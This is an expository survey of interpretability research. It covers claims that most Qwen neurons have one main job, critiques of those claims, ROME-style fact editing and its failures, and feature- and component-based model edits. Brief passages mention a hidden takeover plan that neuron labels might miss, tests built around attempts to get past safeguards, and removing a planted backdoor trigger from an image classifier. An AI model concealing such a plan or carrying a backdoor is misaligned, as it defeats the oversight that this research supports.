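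Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. This claim is weaker than the same claim about whole neurons would be, because a neuron with a different job at each pole counts as two successes. If the two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole.

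The percentage also depends on where the audit draws its lines. Cammarata discusses several choices that change it:

- *How weak an activation still counts.* A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The more of these weak responses an audit includes, the more jobs each pole has.
- *How to set the cutoff.* It can be a percentile of all activations or a fraction of the strongest one.
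- *What counts as one thing.* An audit may treat the same idiom in two languages as one job or two.
- *Which side of the text the tool reads.* The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated jobs until Cammarata noticed that it often predicts the word "boat". His tool had only looked at the words before each activation.

He advises against relying on any single score and says he kept one because early reviewers felt lost without it. He examined some samples more closely and found that about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures when he counted only strong activations, but these samples were small.

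Some readers compared the 90% with a figure from 2023, when Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. As thezvi objects, this isn't a like-for-like comparison. A fairer one uses the same model. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with current AI tools and now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons, so most of the increase since 2023 must come from better tools, a different standard, or both.

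### Testing the neurons of a mixture-of-experts model

The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November and examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The researchers reasoned that neurons might fail as units because they rarely have a recognizable role, because they respond strongly to too many different things, or because their behaviour can't be predicted from a description.

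First they tested how many activations matter. For each token, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neuron activations in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. They did not ablate the shared expert, which is active for every token. They also found that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. But the weak activations may still matter, since a small rise in loss can correspond to a large share of a model's training, as it did in Goodfire's four-layer model.

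Tigges and colleagues investigated what a neuron does by looking at both the texts that activate it and the circuits it takes part in. Each time a neuron is active, the earlier neurons that drive it and the later ones that use its output form a subcircuit. The researchers grouped similar subcircuits into modes, each representing one function of the neuron. One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Texts on different subjects can belong to the same mode if the network handles them in the same way.

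Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. The rest had a few modes, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic. They also use random directions in activation space as baselines. These baselines matter because any direction has some texts that activate it most strongly, and an inventive description might fit those texts too. This happened with autoencoders trained on random networks.

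AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons by running experiments on them, and Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in several ways:

- *Detection.* A second model read a description and judged whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random texts.
- *Simulation.* A model predicted the neuron's activation token by token, in the range where activations are high. Putting these predictions in place of the ablated neuron undid 73% of the damage that could be restored. If a perfect simulation could undo 80 units of damage, this one would undo about 58.
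- *Writing new text.* Using the descriptions, the researchers could produce text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Detection is the easiest of these tests, because even a vague description of a Colorado neuron would separate texts about Colorado from random ones. Simulation is harder and measures an effect on the model itself. But neither test settles the dispute about superposition. A description that listed "cat faces and the fronts of cars" would predict when that neuron is active even if the two have nothing in common. The tests do support the claim that people can describe neurons briefly, and for a complete explanation that matters more than whether each neuron has a single meaning.

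### What learned features add

If neurons were enough, transcoders would add little. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this on 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models by looking for features whose input and output directions both closely match those of a single neuron. In the later layers of most models, these "neuron features" account for about half or more of all feature activations, although they are a minority of the features.

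They were also the only features that reliably reappeared when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random starting point. The other features varied between runs and were worse at matching how the MLP responds to small changes in its input. This suggests that many of them reflect how the transcoder was trained more than how the model works.

Neurons also worked well as a replacement for the full MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest activations in Gemma 3 4B and trained a simple linear correction for the output. With this correction, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with transcoders, although the transcoders reproduced the MLP's output vectors more accurately. Without it, the neurons did worse on both measures. Transcoders therefore use some of their capacity on details that hardly affect the model's predictions.

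At their strongest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but across the full range of activations they were clearly harder. Some very specific features also have no matching neuron. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never was. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, neurons matched 20.1% of the phrases. Few of the transcoder features in early layers correspond to neurons.

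### Disputes over meaning, scale and test data

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, was one of the essay's first prominent critics. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought Cammarata's definition of a neuron with one meaning was too loose, and that several of the examples still looked polysemantic.

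Cammarata concedes much of this in his discussion of thresholds. He argues that the exact count matters little and that why things share a neuron matters more. That is a reasonable answer for someone who wants to describe the network, since a neuron with three known functions is still usable. It is a weaker defence of recursive generalization, because a loose standard for what counts as related makes the hypothesis hard to refute.

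Nanda also worries, as Hindustan Times reports it, that understanding some of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete picture. When a neuron for pointed objects is active together with a neuron for socks, it might be part of a plan to take over the world, and labelling both neurons correctly would not reveal the plan. Cammarata, by contrast, expects each neuron to become easier to understand as researchers explain the ones around it, so a whole network may be easier to explain than a chosen part. He says the idea that this might be most of what interpretability needs is highly speculative.

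*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), posted on 28 November, reports how the number of neurons needed changes with model size. The companion study had measured sparsity in one model. The group tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, of which 17 were dense (without separate experts) and six used a mixture of experts. They fixed the rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token.

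| Dense family | Sizes, in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number that matter on each token still grows about twentyfold. A full account of one prediction therefore gets longer as models grow, even if every neuron in it has a perfect label. This is consistent with the claim that each neuron has one main job. The agreement circuit has only 200 neurons because it just had to preserve a choice between two verb forms, while these experiments test the model's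 predictions on ordinary text.

The group also questions how far Goodfire's figure depends on the model's design. When they included the shared expert, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the active neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together reduced this to 12% for the same rise in loss. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. The neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, so much of the apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The group had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. They invited Goodfire to respond and plan to test the 90% estimate next.

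The choice of text can also affect the results. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that interpretability is most useful when a model meets something new, so success on familiar text is not enough. The post suggests testing on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, strings of nonsense, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and attempts to get around safeguards. It also proposes the standard that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. The 95% detection score doesn't meet this standard because it concerns when a neuron is active, not what the model does next.

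Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells interpretability. IBTimes UK reports that the company was worth $1.25 billion in February 2026. Head Topics cites academics who urged caution because the essay had not been peer reviewed. Results from outside the company, by Transluce and by Shabalin and Piotrowski, support part of Goodfire's case, but mostly for strong activations and later layers.

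### What a dictionary of neurons would leave out

Even with an accurate description of every neuron in a model, researchers would still have to explain how the neurons work together. In another Goodfire study, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (November 2026), Shilov, Fel and colleagues measured how often small groups of neurons can explain what a layer contributes. They recorded the most influential neurons in Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts, connected those that appeared together more often than chance would predict, and used an algorithm to divide the resulting network into groups they call communities.

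One community has six neurons across six layers and makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", ablating these neurons changed the predictions by a median KL divergence of 4.99. Ablating all of the 86,016 neurons in those layers except these six and four others that are active on many kinds of text gave a divergence of just 0.053. Removing any one of the six does almost no damage, because they all push the output in the same direction.

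Such clear cases are uncommon. A community explains a set of layers on a prompt only if ablating it substantially changes the prediction, and keeping it while ablating the other neurons in those layers preserves the prediction. With communities of up to 128 neurons, Shilov and colleagues could explain the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least 12 of the model's 32 layers on 3.3%. The method may have missed communities on some of the remaining prompts, and other prompts may depend on too many neurons for any small group to be enough.

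Attention is a larger gap. An MLP neuron works at one position in the text, so a dictionary of neurons can't explain how information gets there from other positions. Shilov and colleagues found seven neurons that the model needs to copy a file name from earlier in a text. They suggest that these neurons work with induction heads, the attention heads that find earlier occurrences of repeated text, but they did not test this. Their ablations change only MLP neurons at the last position and leave all the attention heads in place.

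The descriptions also leave out weak activations. They are most accurate where a neuron is strongly active, but ablating everything else makes the model measurably worse. To reproduce a forward pass exactly, including its mistakes, researchers would have to explain the combined effect of thousands of small contributions that don't fit the neurons' main descriptions.

Even accurate descriptions of strong activations describe only individual units. Feucht and others (2026), cited by Shilov and colleagues, found 28 neurons in a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B that carry out addition in base 10. The model uses them for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. The neurons form groups that follow waves of different periods, much as the small networks trained on modular addition used several frequencies. A description of one of these neurons could list the numbers that activate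 it, but finding the method of addition requires analysing the groups together.

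## Rewriting a fact: rank-one edits in GPT models

Researchers used a partial explanation of a language model to change it years before anyone claimed to have described most of a model's neurons. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) made the first prominent attempt with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They proposed an account of where GPT models store facts such as the location of the Space Needle, then rewrote single facts by changing one weight matrix. They took the success of these edits as evidence for their account.

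### Tracing a fact to the middle layers

Meng and colleagues located facts with causal tracing, which takes three runs:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and store all its activations.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", and run the model again. The probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one activation to its value from the first run. The recovery in the probability of "Seattle" is that activation's effect.

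The experiment covered 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6.

From this they inferred that the MLPs in the middle layers act as a key-value store. The key is the pattern of neuron activations at the subject's last token. The MLP's output matrix turns the key into a value, a vector that contains properties of the subject. Attention in later layers then copies the requested property to the end of the text. They also conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well.

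### The edit and its side effects

Let W be the output matrix of one MLP, k the key for the subject and v a value that would produce the new answer. ROME looks for a matrix that sends k exactly to v and otherwise changes the outputs for existing keys as little as possible. The solution is

W′ = W + L (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with L = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The matrix C records which directions the existing keys occupy, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. To get k, they averaged the activations at the subject's last token over 50 short random texts that end with the subject. To get v, they used gradient descent to find a vector that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "[subject] is a". They used their account of the model to decide where the edit goes and what form it takes, but nobody has to understand the numbers in v.

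A two-dimensional example shows where side effects come from. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). Then L = (−1, 1), and the new matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). It sends k to (0, 1), as wanted. But it also sends the key (0.6, 0.8), which W left unchanged, to (0, 1.4). This key overlaps with k by 0.6, so it receives 0.6 of the change. The key (0, 1) is at right angles to k and stays as it was. In general, the edit changes the output for any other key q by

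(v − Wk) × (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The factor C⁻¹ turns the edit away from directions that many existing keys share, but some overlap usually remains. Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* calls for researchers to predict an edit's side effects before making it. They can do this for a single matrix with this formula, but it doesn't show what the later layers do with the changed output.

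The account also implies that a new value v for the Space Needle replaces everything this layer retrieves about it, including its height and architect, because the key depends on the subject and not on the question that follows. Only the search for v can preserve those other facts.

### The reported success rates

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements to edit into a model. The table shows results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of them.

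| Method | New answer more likely than the old one | The same on rephrased prompts | Similar subjects keep their right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND, a trained network that computes edits | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

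Only ROME did well in all three columns. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer, as it had before the edit. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, which matched the tracing results.

These percentages are easier to reach than they look, because an edit counts as a success when the new answer becomes more likely than the old one, even if the model would output something else. The logit difference in the indirect object task had the same limitation.

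### Where tracing points and where edits work

Meng and colleagues had compared tracing and editing using averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared them fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, completes correctly. Tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and its successor had edited models successfully.

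They then edited each fact at nine layers and scored each edit by how much of the possible rise in the new answer's probability it achieved. For example, a rise from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.5. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. It should be positive if tracing shows where to edit. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

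These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with other measures of success, with GPT-2 XL and with fine-tuning. They also tried tasks closer to tracing, such as erasing a fact, strengthening it, or making the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject. Across these tasks and editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variance. The relationship was strongest when the edit used the same noisy input as tracing.

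The mismatch may mean that the explanation was wrong, or at least less precise than it seemed. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated the tracing on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of facts. Instead of adding noise, they swapped the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. The clear peak around layer 16 almost disappeared. It was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping, depending on how many layers they restored together. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that ordinary text never produces. But they don't call the noise results illusory, and swapping gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks. Hase and colleagues also found the mismatch when they located facts by zero ablation, so noise can't fully explain it.

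The explanation may also be correct but incomplete. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a strong enough change in one layer could override what the others have contributed. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. They find this puzzling because earlier research had shown that swapping a transformer's layers can badly damage the model. Their suggestion resembles the conjecture about interchangeable middle layers, but ROME also works well outside the middle.

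*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how an edit can work in a place where the model doesn't store the fact. Suppose a layer has two activations, and only the second affects later layers. The first is 1 on prompts about Paris and −1 on prompts about Rome, and the second is 0 on both. A researcher replaces the Rome prompt's component along the diagonal (1, 1) with the Paris prompt's. This turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1), so the second activation becomes 1 and the output can change to "Paris". The diagonal seems to store the city, although the model normally never uses it that way. Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small, in an MLP that contributes almost nothing to the indirect object task. They also showed that swaps along a single direction correspond approximately to rank-one edits. A successful edit may therefore have created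 a new route to the answer instead of changing the one the model used.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact during a forward pass, and editing shows where a change can alter the output. This reading seems the most convincing because it explains how ROME can work so well in layers where tracing finds little. It doesn't weaken the case for MLPs in factual recall, which rests on tracing and other studies, but it does mean that a successful edit is not evidence that a particular layer stores a particular fact.

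The older assumption has survived in later research. *EngramEdit* (2026) still describes causal tracing as the step that identifies which layer to edit or motivates a fixed choice of layer. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) edited medical facts at different layers, found that layers 4 to 8 worked best, and concluded that models store medical knowledge mainly in shallow layers. Hase and colleagues had already questioned this inference from where edits work best to where knowledge is stored. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026), however, says that causal tracing is often imprecise and that the circuits behind a fact typically span many layers.

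### Facts that should change with the edit

A changed fact usually implies others. If Lionel Messi joins a team in another country, the league he plays in and his country of residence should change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested thousands of edits for such consequences. They counted only successful edits, and only questions about facts the model had known beforehand. Even so, average accuracy was between 38% and 66%, depending on the model and the editing method.

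On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 26.5% on facts that follow logically from the edit, such as a sibling relation in the opposite direction, and about 38% on questions that combine the edited fact with another one. It scored only 37.6% on other facts about the same subject, which the edit should have left unchanged. This would be expected if a single key retrieves everything about a subject.

The key also helps explain which related answers an edit changes. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, a question about "Prince Roger Nelson" probably produces a similar key, and every method had at least 86.8% accuracy on such aliases. But a question about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't mention Prince, so the edited layer may never receive his key. According to *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), an editor must also handle the two directions of a fact separately,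 such as "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook".

In a sample of ROME's failures on LLaMA, a model with seven billion parameters, the model avoided answering in 45% of cases, gave a wrong or unrelated answer in 34.5%, and repeated its old answer in 20.5%. Cohen and colleagues got better results without editing any weights, by starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact. On LLaMA, this method scored 29 percentage points higher than ROME. The model can evidently infer many of the new fact's consequences when it reads that fact in the prompt, so the difficulty lies at least partly in how ROME stores it.

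### Success under realistic conditions

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, used editing for its practical purpose, correcting a model's wrong answers. Six editing methods on Llama-2-7b-chat corrected an average of 38.5% of them, while earlier evaluations had reported roughly 96%. ROME corrected 58.5%, but it scored 95.5% on the same questions under the older kind of test.

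Much of the difference came from how earlier researchers tested edits. They used teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct beginning of the answer at every step. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model starts with the wrong name, the test still supplies "Wilhelm" before checking the next token. They also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. One edited model correctly answered "April 1st" to a question about April Fools' Day, then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". On Llama-3-8b, letting the model generate text until it stopped on its own lowered ROME's success rate from 78.3% to 55.6%.

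Another test compares an edit's success with the model's overuse of the new answer. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports an efficacy of 98.0% for ROME's successor MEMIT on one benchmark, and a hallucination score of 95.7%, where lower is better. Scores this close suggest that the edited model gives the new answer almost regardless of whether the prompt calls for it.

### Many edits to one model

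Side effects add up when researchers edit the same model repeatedly. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes a steady loss of other facts, followed by a sudden collapse. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 consecutive edits to each of three models. Afterwards, the models edited with ROME or MEMIT had at most 0.2% accuracy on the edited questions and had lost almost all the unrelated answers that the researchers checked.

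MEMIT, which *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* introduced, spreads its changes over several layers and can insert many facts at once. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that it pursues the same goal as ROME but no longer insists that each new key reach its value exactly. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives its update for one layer as

Δ = (M − WK) Kᵀ (C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

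where K contains the new keys and M their target values. In return for less exact edits, MEMIT disturbs existing keys less.

*AlphaEdit* (2024) tries to prevent the disturbance by projecting the update Δ onto the null space of the existing keys, meaning the directions orthogonal to all of them. If P is this projection and K₀ contains the existing keys, then PK₀ = 0, so adding ΔP to W leaves the output for every existing key unchanged. The table shows all three methods applied to the earlier example. The AlphaEdit row uses ROME's update, projected to protect the key (0.6, 0.8), and omits the further terms of the full method.

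| Method | Edited key (1, 0), target (0, 1) | Key (0.6, 0.8) | Key (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | (0, 1) | (0, 1.4) | (0, 1) |
| MEMIT, one layer | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.3, 1.1) | (0, 1) |
| AlphaEdit, simplified | (0.36, 0.64) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.48, 0.52) |

The projection protects the chosen key completely, but the edit gets only 64% of the way to its target and disturbs a key that ROME did not affect. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) points out the same weakness in real models, where an edit is weaker when its key overlaps with the protected directions. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so it has more room to avoid conflicts.

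The guarantee also depends on knowing the existing keys. Editors estimate the null space from a limited sample of text, so the estimate is approximate. *BetaEdit* (2026) measured, in Llama 3 8B, how much AlphaEdit changes the outputs it is supposed to protect. The changes grew with the number of edits and were often larger than MEMIT's. According to *FedAlphaEdit* (2026), a newer method, EvoEdit, lets the null space change as edits accumulate.

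Results from 2026 differ widely on how many edits a model can take before its performance declines. *HiEdit*, which uses reinforcement learning, reports scores close to the original model's on most general language tasks after 10,000 edits, and strong performance up to 20,000. ROME and MEMIT scored close to zero in HiEdit's test with 8,000 edits. But *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, which tests whether edited models can use new facts when following instructions, reports a decline after far fewer edits. On Llama-3.1-8B, its own method's score fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40. The two studies measure different abilities, so preserving a model's general skills through thousands of edits doesn't show that it can use each new fact flexibly.

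Ordinary fine-tuning, which requires no account of how a model stores or recalls a fact, has become a serious competitor to specialised editors. In Yang and colleagues' test with 1,000 edits, a fine-tuning method still corrected the answers to 40.5% of the questions, while the other methods averaged 9.3%. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) attributes fine-tuning's earlier poor reputation to unsuitable implementations, and finds it competitive with specialised editors when researchers use standard mini-batch training.

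## What an edit based on an explanation has to get right

ROME rewrites single facts, but many useful edits remove or change a mechanism that operates on many inputs. For example, someone might want a classifier to stop using people's gender to guess their profession. No test set can contain every input that such an edit should affect, so the editor has to rely more on an explanation of what the model does.

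### Removing gender from a profession classifier

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced SHIFT, a method in which people inspect the features in a circuit and delete those that shouldn't matter. The paper tested it on a classifier that labels short biographies as those of professors or nurses. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so gender perfectly predicted profession. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

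The classifier was a linear one that used the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Marks and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on every layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream, then looked for the features that affected the classifier's loss. If m is the loss and a is a feature's value, the effect of deleting the feature is

effect = m(0) − m(a)

Measuring this directly takes a separate run for every feature, so they estimated it from gradients at ten points between 0 and a. An example shows why one gradient isn't enough. Suppose m = ReLU(a − 1) and a = 3, so setting a to 0 changes m by −2. The gradient at 3 is 1, which gives an estimate of 1 × (0 − 3) = −3. At 0, 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 2.7, the gradient is 0 four times and 1 six times, so the average is 0.6 and the estimate is 0.6 × (0 − 3) = −1.8.

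The resulting circuit had 67 features. Marks and colleagues looked at the texts that activated each feature and the tokens it made more likely, and judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted words associated with women in women's biographies. They set all 55 to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the edited classifier on the original biographies.

The table shows the results on the balanced set. A classifier that ignores gender would agree with it 50% of the time.

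| Classifier | Right about profession | Agrees with gender | Right about profession in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons deleted, chosen with the balanced set | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features deleted, chosen with the balanced set | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
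| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT did better on all three measures than concept bottleneck probing, which trains a classifier whose only inputs are how closely a text's representation matches each concept on a list. SHIFT also did at least as well as deleting the 55 features with the largest measured effect on gender accuracy. Choosing those 55 required labelled examples of male nurses and female professors, but SHIFT used no such examples and chose features by their meanings instead.

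Marks and colleagues gave up on applying SHIFT to neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. But their "neurons" included entries of vectors that no non-linear step had produced. Transluce later got much smaller circuits by using MLP activations, which a non-linear step does produce, so the earlier comparison may understate what neurons can do. The researchers who judged the features also knew that gender was the unwanted signal, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would recognize an unwanted signal they weren't expecting.

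### Editing without knowing what the parts mean

An editor can also choose parts by their measured effects alone. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, did this with a method called COAR, mostly on image classifiers. Its components are small groups of weights, such as the filters of a convolutional network. For each image, they deleted random sets of components tens of thousands of times and recorded the margin, which is the logit of the right class minus the highest logit of any wrong class. They then fitted a linear formula:

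margin ≈ b + Σ w_c, summed over the components c that remain

A negative w_c means that the component lowers the margin on this image. To plan an edit, Shah and colleagues compared each component's scores on target images, where behaviour should change, with its scores on reference images, where it should not:

t_c = (average w_c on targets − average w_c on references) / standard error of the difference

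They deleted the components with the most negative t_c to improve performance on the targets, or those with the most positive t_c to reduce it.

| Edit | Components deleted | Effect on the target | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a photo of a ballpoint pen classified as a keyboard | 3 of 22,720 | Now right | Average margin unchanged |
| Forget the class "chain-link fence" | 8 of 22,720 | Accuracy from 66% to 20% | Overall accuracy preserved |
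| Improve the worst group of bird photos | 210 of 22,720 | Accuracy from 64% to 83% | Average accuracy preserved |
| Improve the worst group of face photos | 26 of 22,720 | Accuracy from 47% to 85% | Test accuracy fell by 5% |
| Remove a planted trigger, a blue square that makes the model answer "airplane" | 25 of 2,306 | Accuracy with the trigger from 37% to 84% | Changed by at most 1% |

These edits needed examples that separate the wanted behaviour from the unwanted one, such as ten pairs of images with and without the blue square, but they needed no explanation of what any filter detects. COAR would have had no such examples in the biographies of male professors and female nurses.

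### A repair to a model that repeated itself

Researchers at MIT asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model thousands of times smaller. They reported the resulting edit in a blog post, which Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* dates to 2 November 2026.

A Chinese news article, IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, reports that in 85 of 96 initial answers to mathematics problems, the small model repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Astra could inspect the weights with Python and use up to 50 rounds of forward passes on practice problems. It found a direction associated with repetition that the MLPs in layers 15 and 19 write to the residual stream, and weakened it by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share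 of answers cut off at the limit fell from 93% to 33.1%.

By this account, the edit rested on a narrow explanation. Astra had identified why answers failed and which layers contributed, but not how the model does mathematics. A control experiment with Gemma 3 270M supports the diagnosis. That model rarely repeats itself in this way, and Astra could raise its score only from 6.8% to 7.7%. However, *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that a successful edit may come from search rather than understanding, and the practice runs gave Astra a chance to search.

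### From a description to particular weights

People usually describe the change they want at the level of the task or the algorithm, and an editor has to translate it into a change in specific weights. This is easiest when the weights came from an algorithm. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) examined a network that Astra had written by hand to play the game Breakout. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero in the version the MIT researchers described. Two AI models translated a network of this kind back into Python code without running it, and the code chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Two units track the ball's direction, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. Anyone who wanted to change one of these steps would know which weights to edit.

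Ordinary trained networks come with no such program. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognizes handwritten digits, the networks it wrote were right about 50% of the time, compared with 82% for a simple method that matches each image to an average digit and 97% for a trained network. So knowing what a network should do is not enough to find suitable weights.

Neither SHIFT nor COAR fully translates a meaning into a change in weights. SHIFT starts from a meaning, but it removes features from the activations and leaves the language model's weights unchanged. COAR changes weights directly, but it starts from examples. Barez points to PISCES, a 2025 method for erasing concepts from the weights, as one tool that could connect meanings to weights. The translation only has to be right for the mechanism being repaired, so a partial explanation can be enough.

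### Every route to the behaviour

Removing one mechanism may have little effect if the network has another that does the same thing. In GPT-2 small, for example, removing only the name movers would not stop the model from choosing the right name, because the backup heads take over.

COAR's linear formula is particularly likely to miss backups. Suppose an image's margin stays at 10 unless two components are both deleted, in which case it falls to 0. If each random trial deletes 5% of all components, about one trial in 400 will delete both. The best linear fit therefore gives each component a score of only about 0.5. It predicts that deleting both will lower the margin by about 1, but the margin actually falls by 10.

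The biography classifier is harder to judge. After SHIFT, its accuracy in the worst group was still 16 percentage points below that of a classifier trained on balanced data, possibly because some information about gender still reached its output. But retraining closed most of this gap, even though the retraining data contained no male nurses or female professors. Much of the gap therefore probably came from damage to useful information about profession. The autoencoders also failed to reproduce between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations, and a person can't inspect information that passes through this error.

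Barez proposes a "whack-a-mole" check for whether an edited network produces the same behaviour by another route. After removing the influence of a patient's age from a medical model, researchers would test whether it now relies on the date of birth. Finding a replacement shows that the edit was too narrow, but finding none rules out only the substitutes they tested. To be sure that no other route exists, researchers would need to account for everything in the network that could produce the behaviour. Of the requirements for an edit, this one comes closest to needing a complete explanation.

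### Side effects predicted before the edit

COAR's formula can forecast the effect of deleting components, because anyone can add up the scores beforehand. In an image classifier with 22,720 components, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the measured effects of deleting a random 5% of them. Forecasts based on deleting one component at a time had a correlation of only 0.34. But a correlation of 0.65 accounts for only about 42% of the variance, and in a smaller network the forecasts became less accurate as Shah and colleagues deleted more components. The forecasts also cover only the images for which someone has calculated scores.

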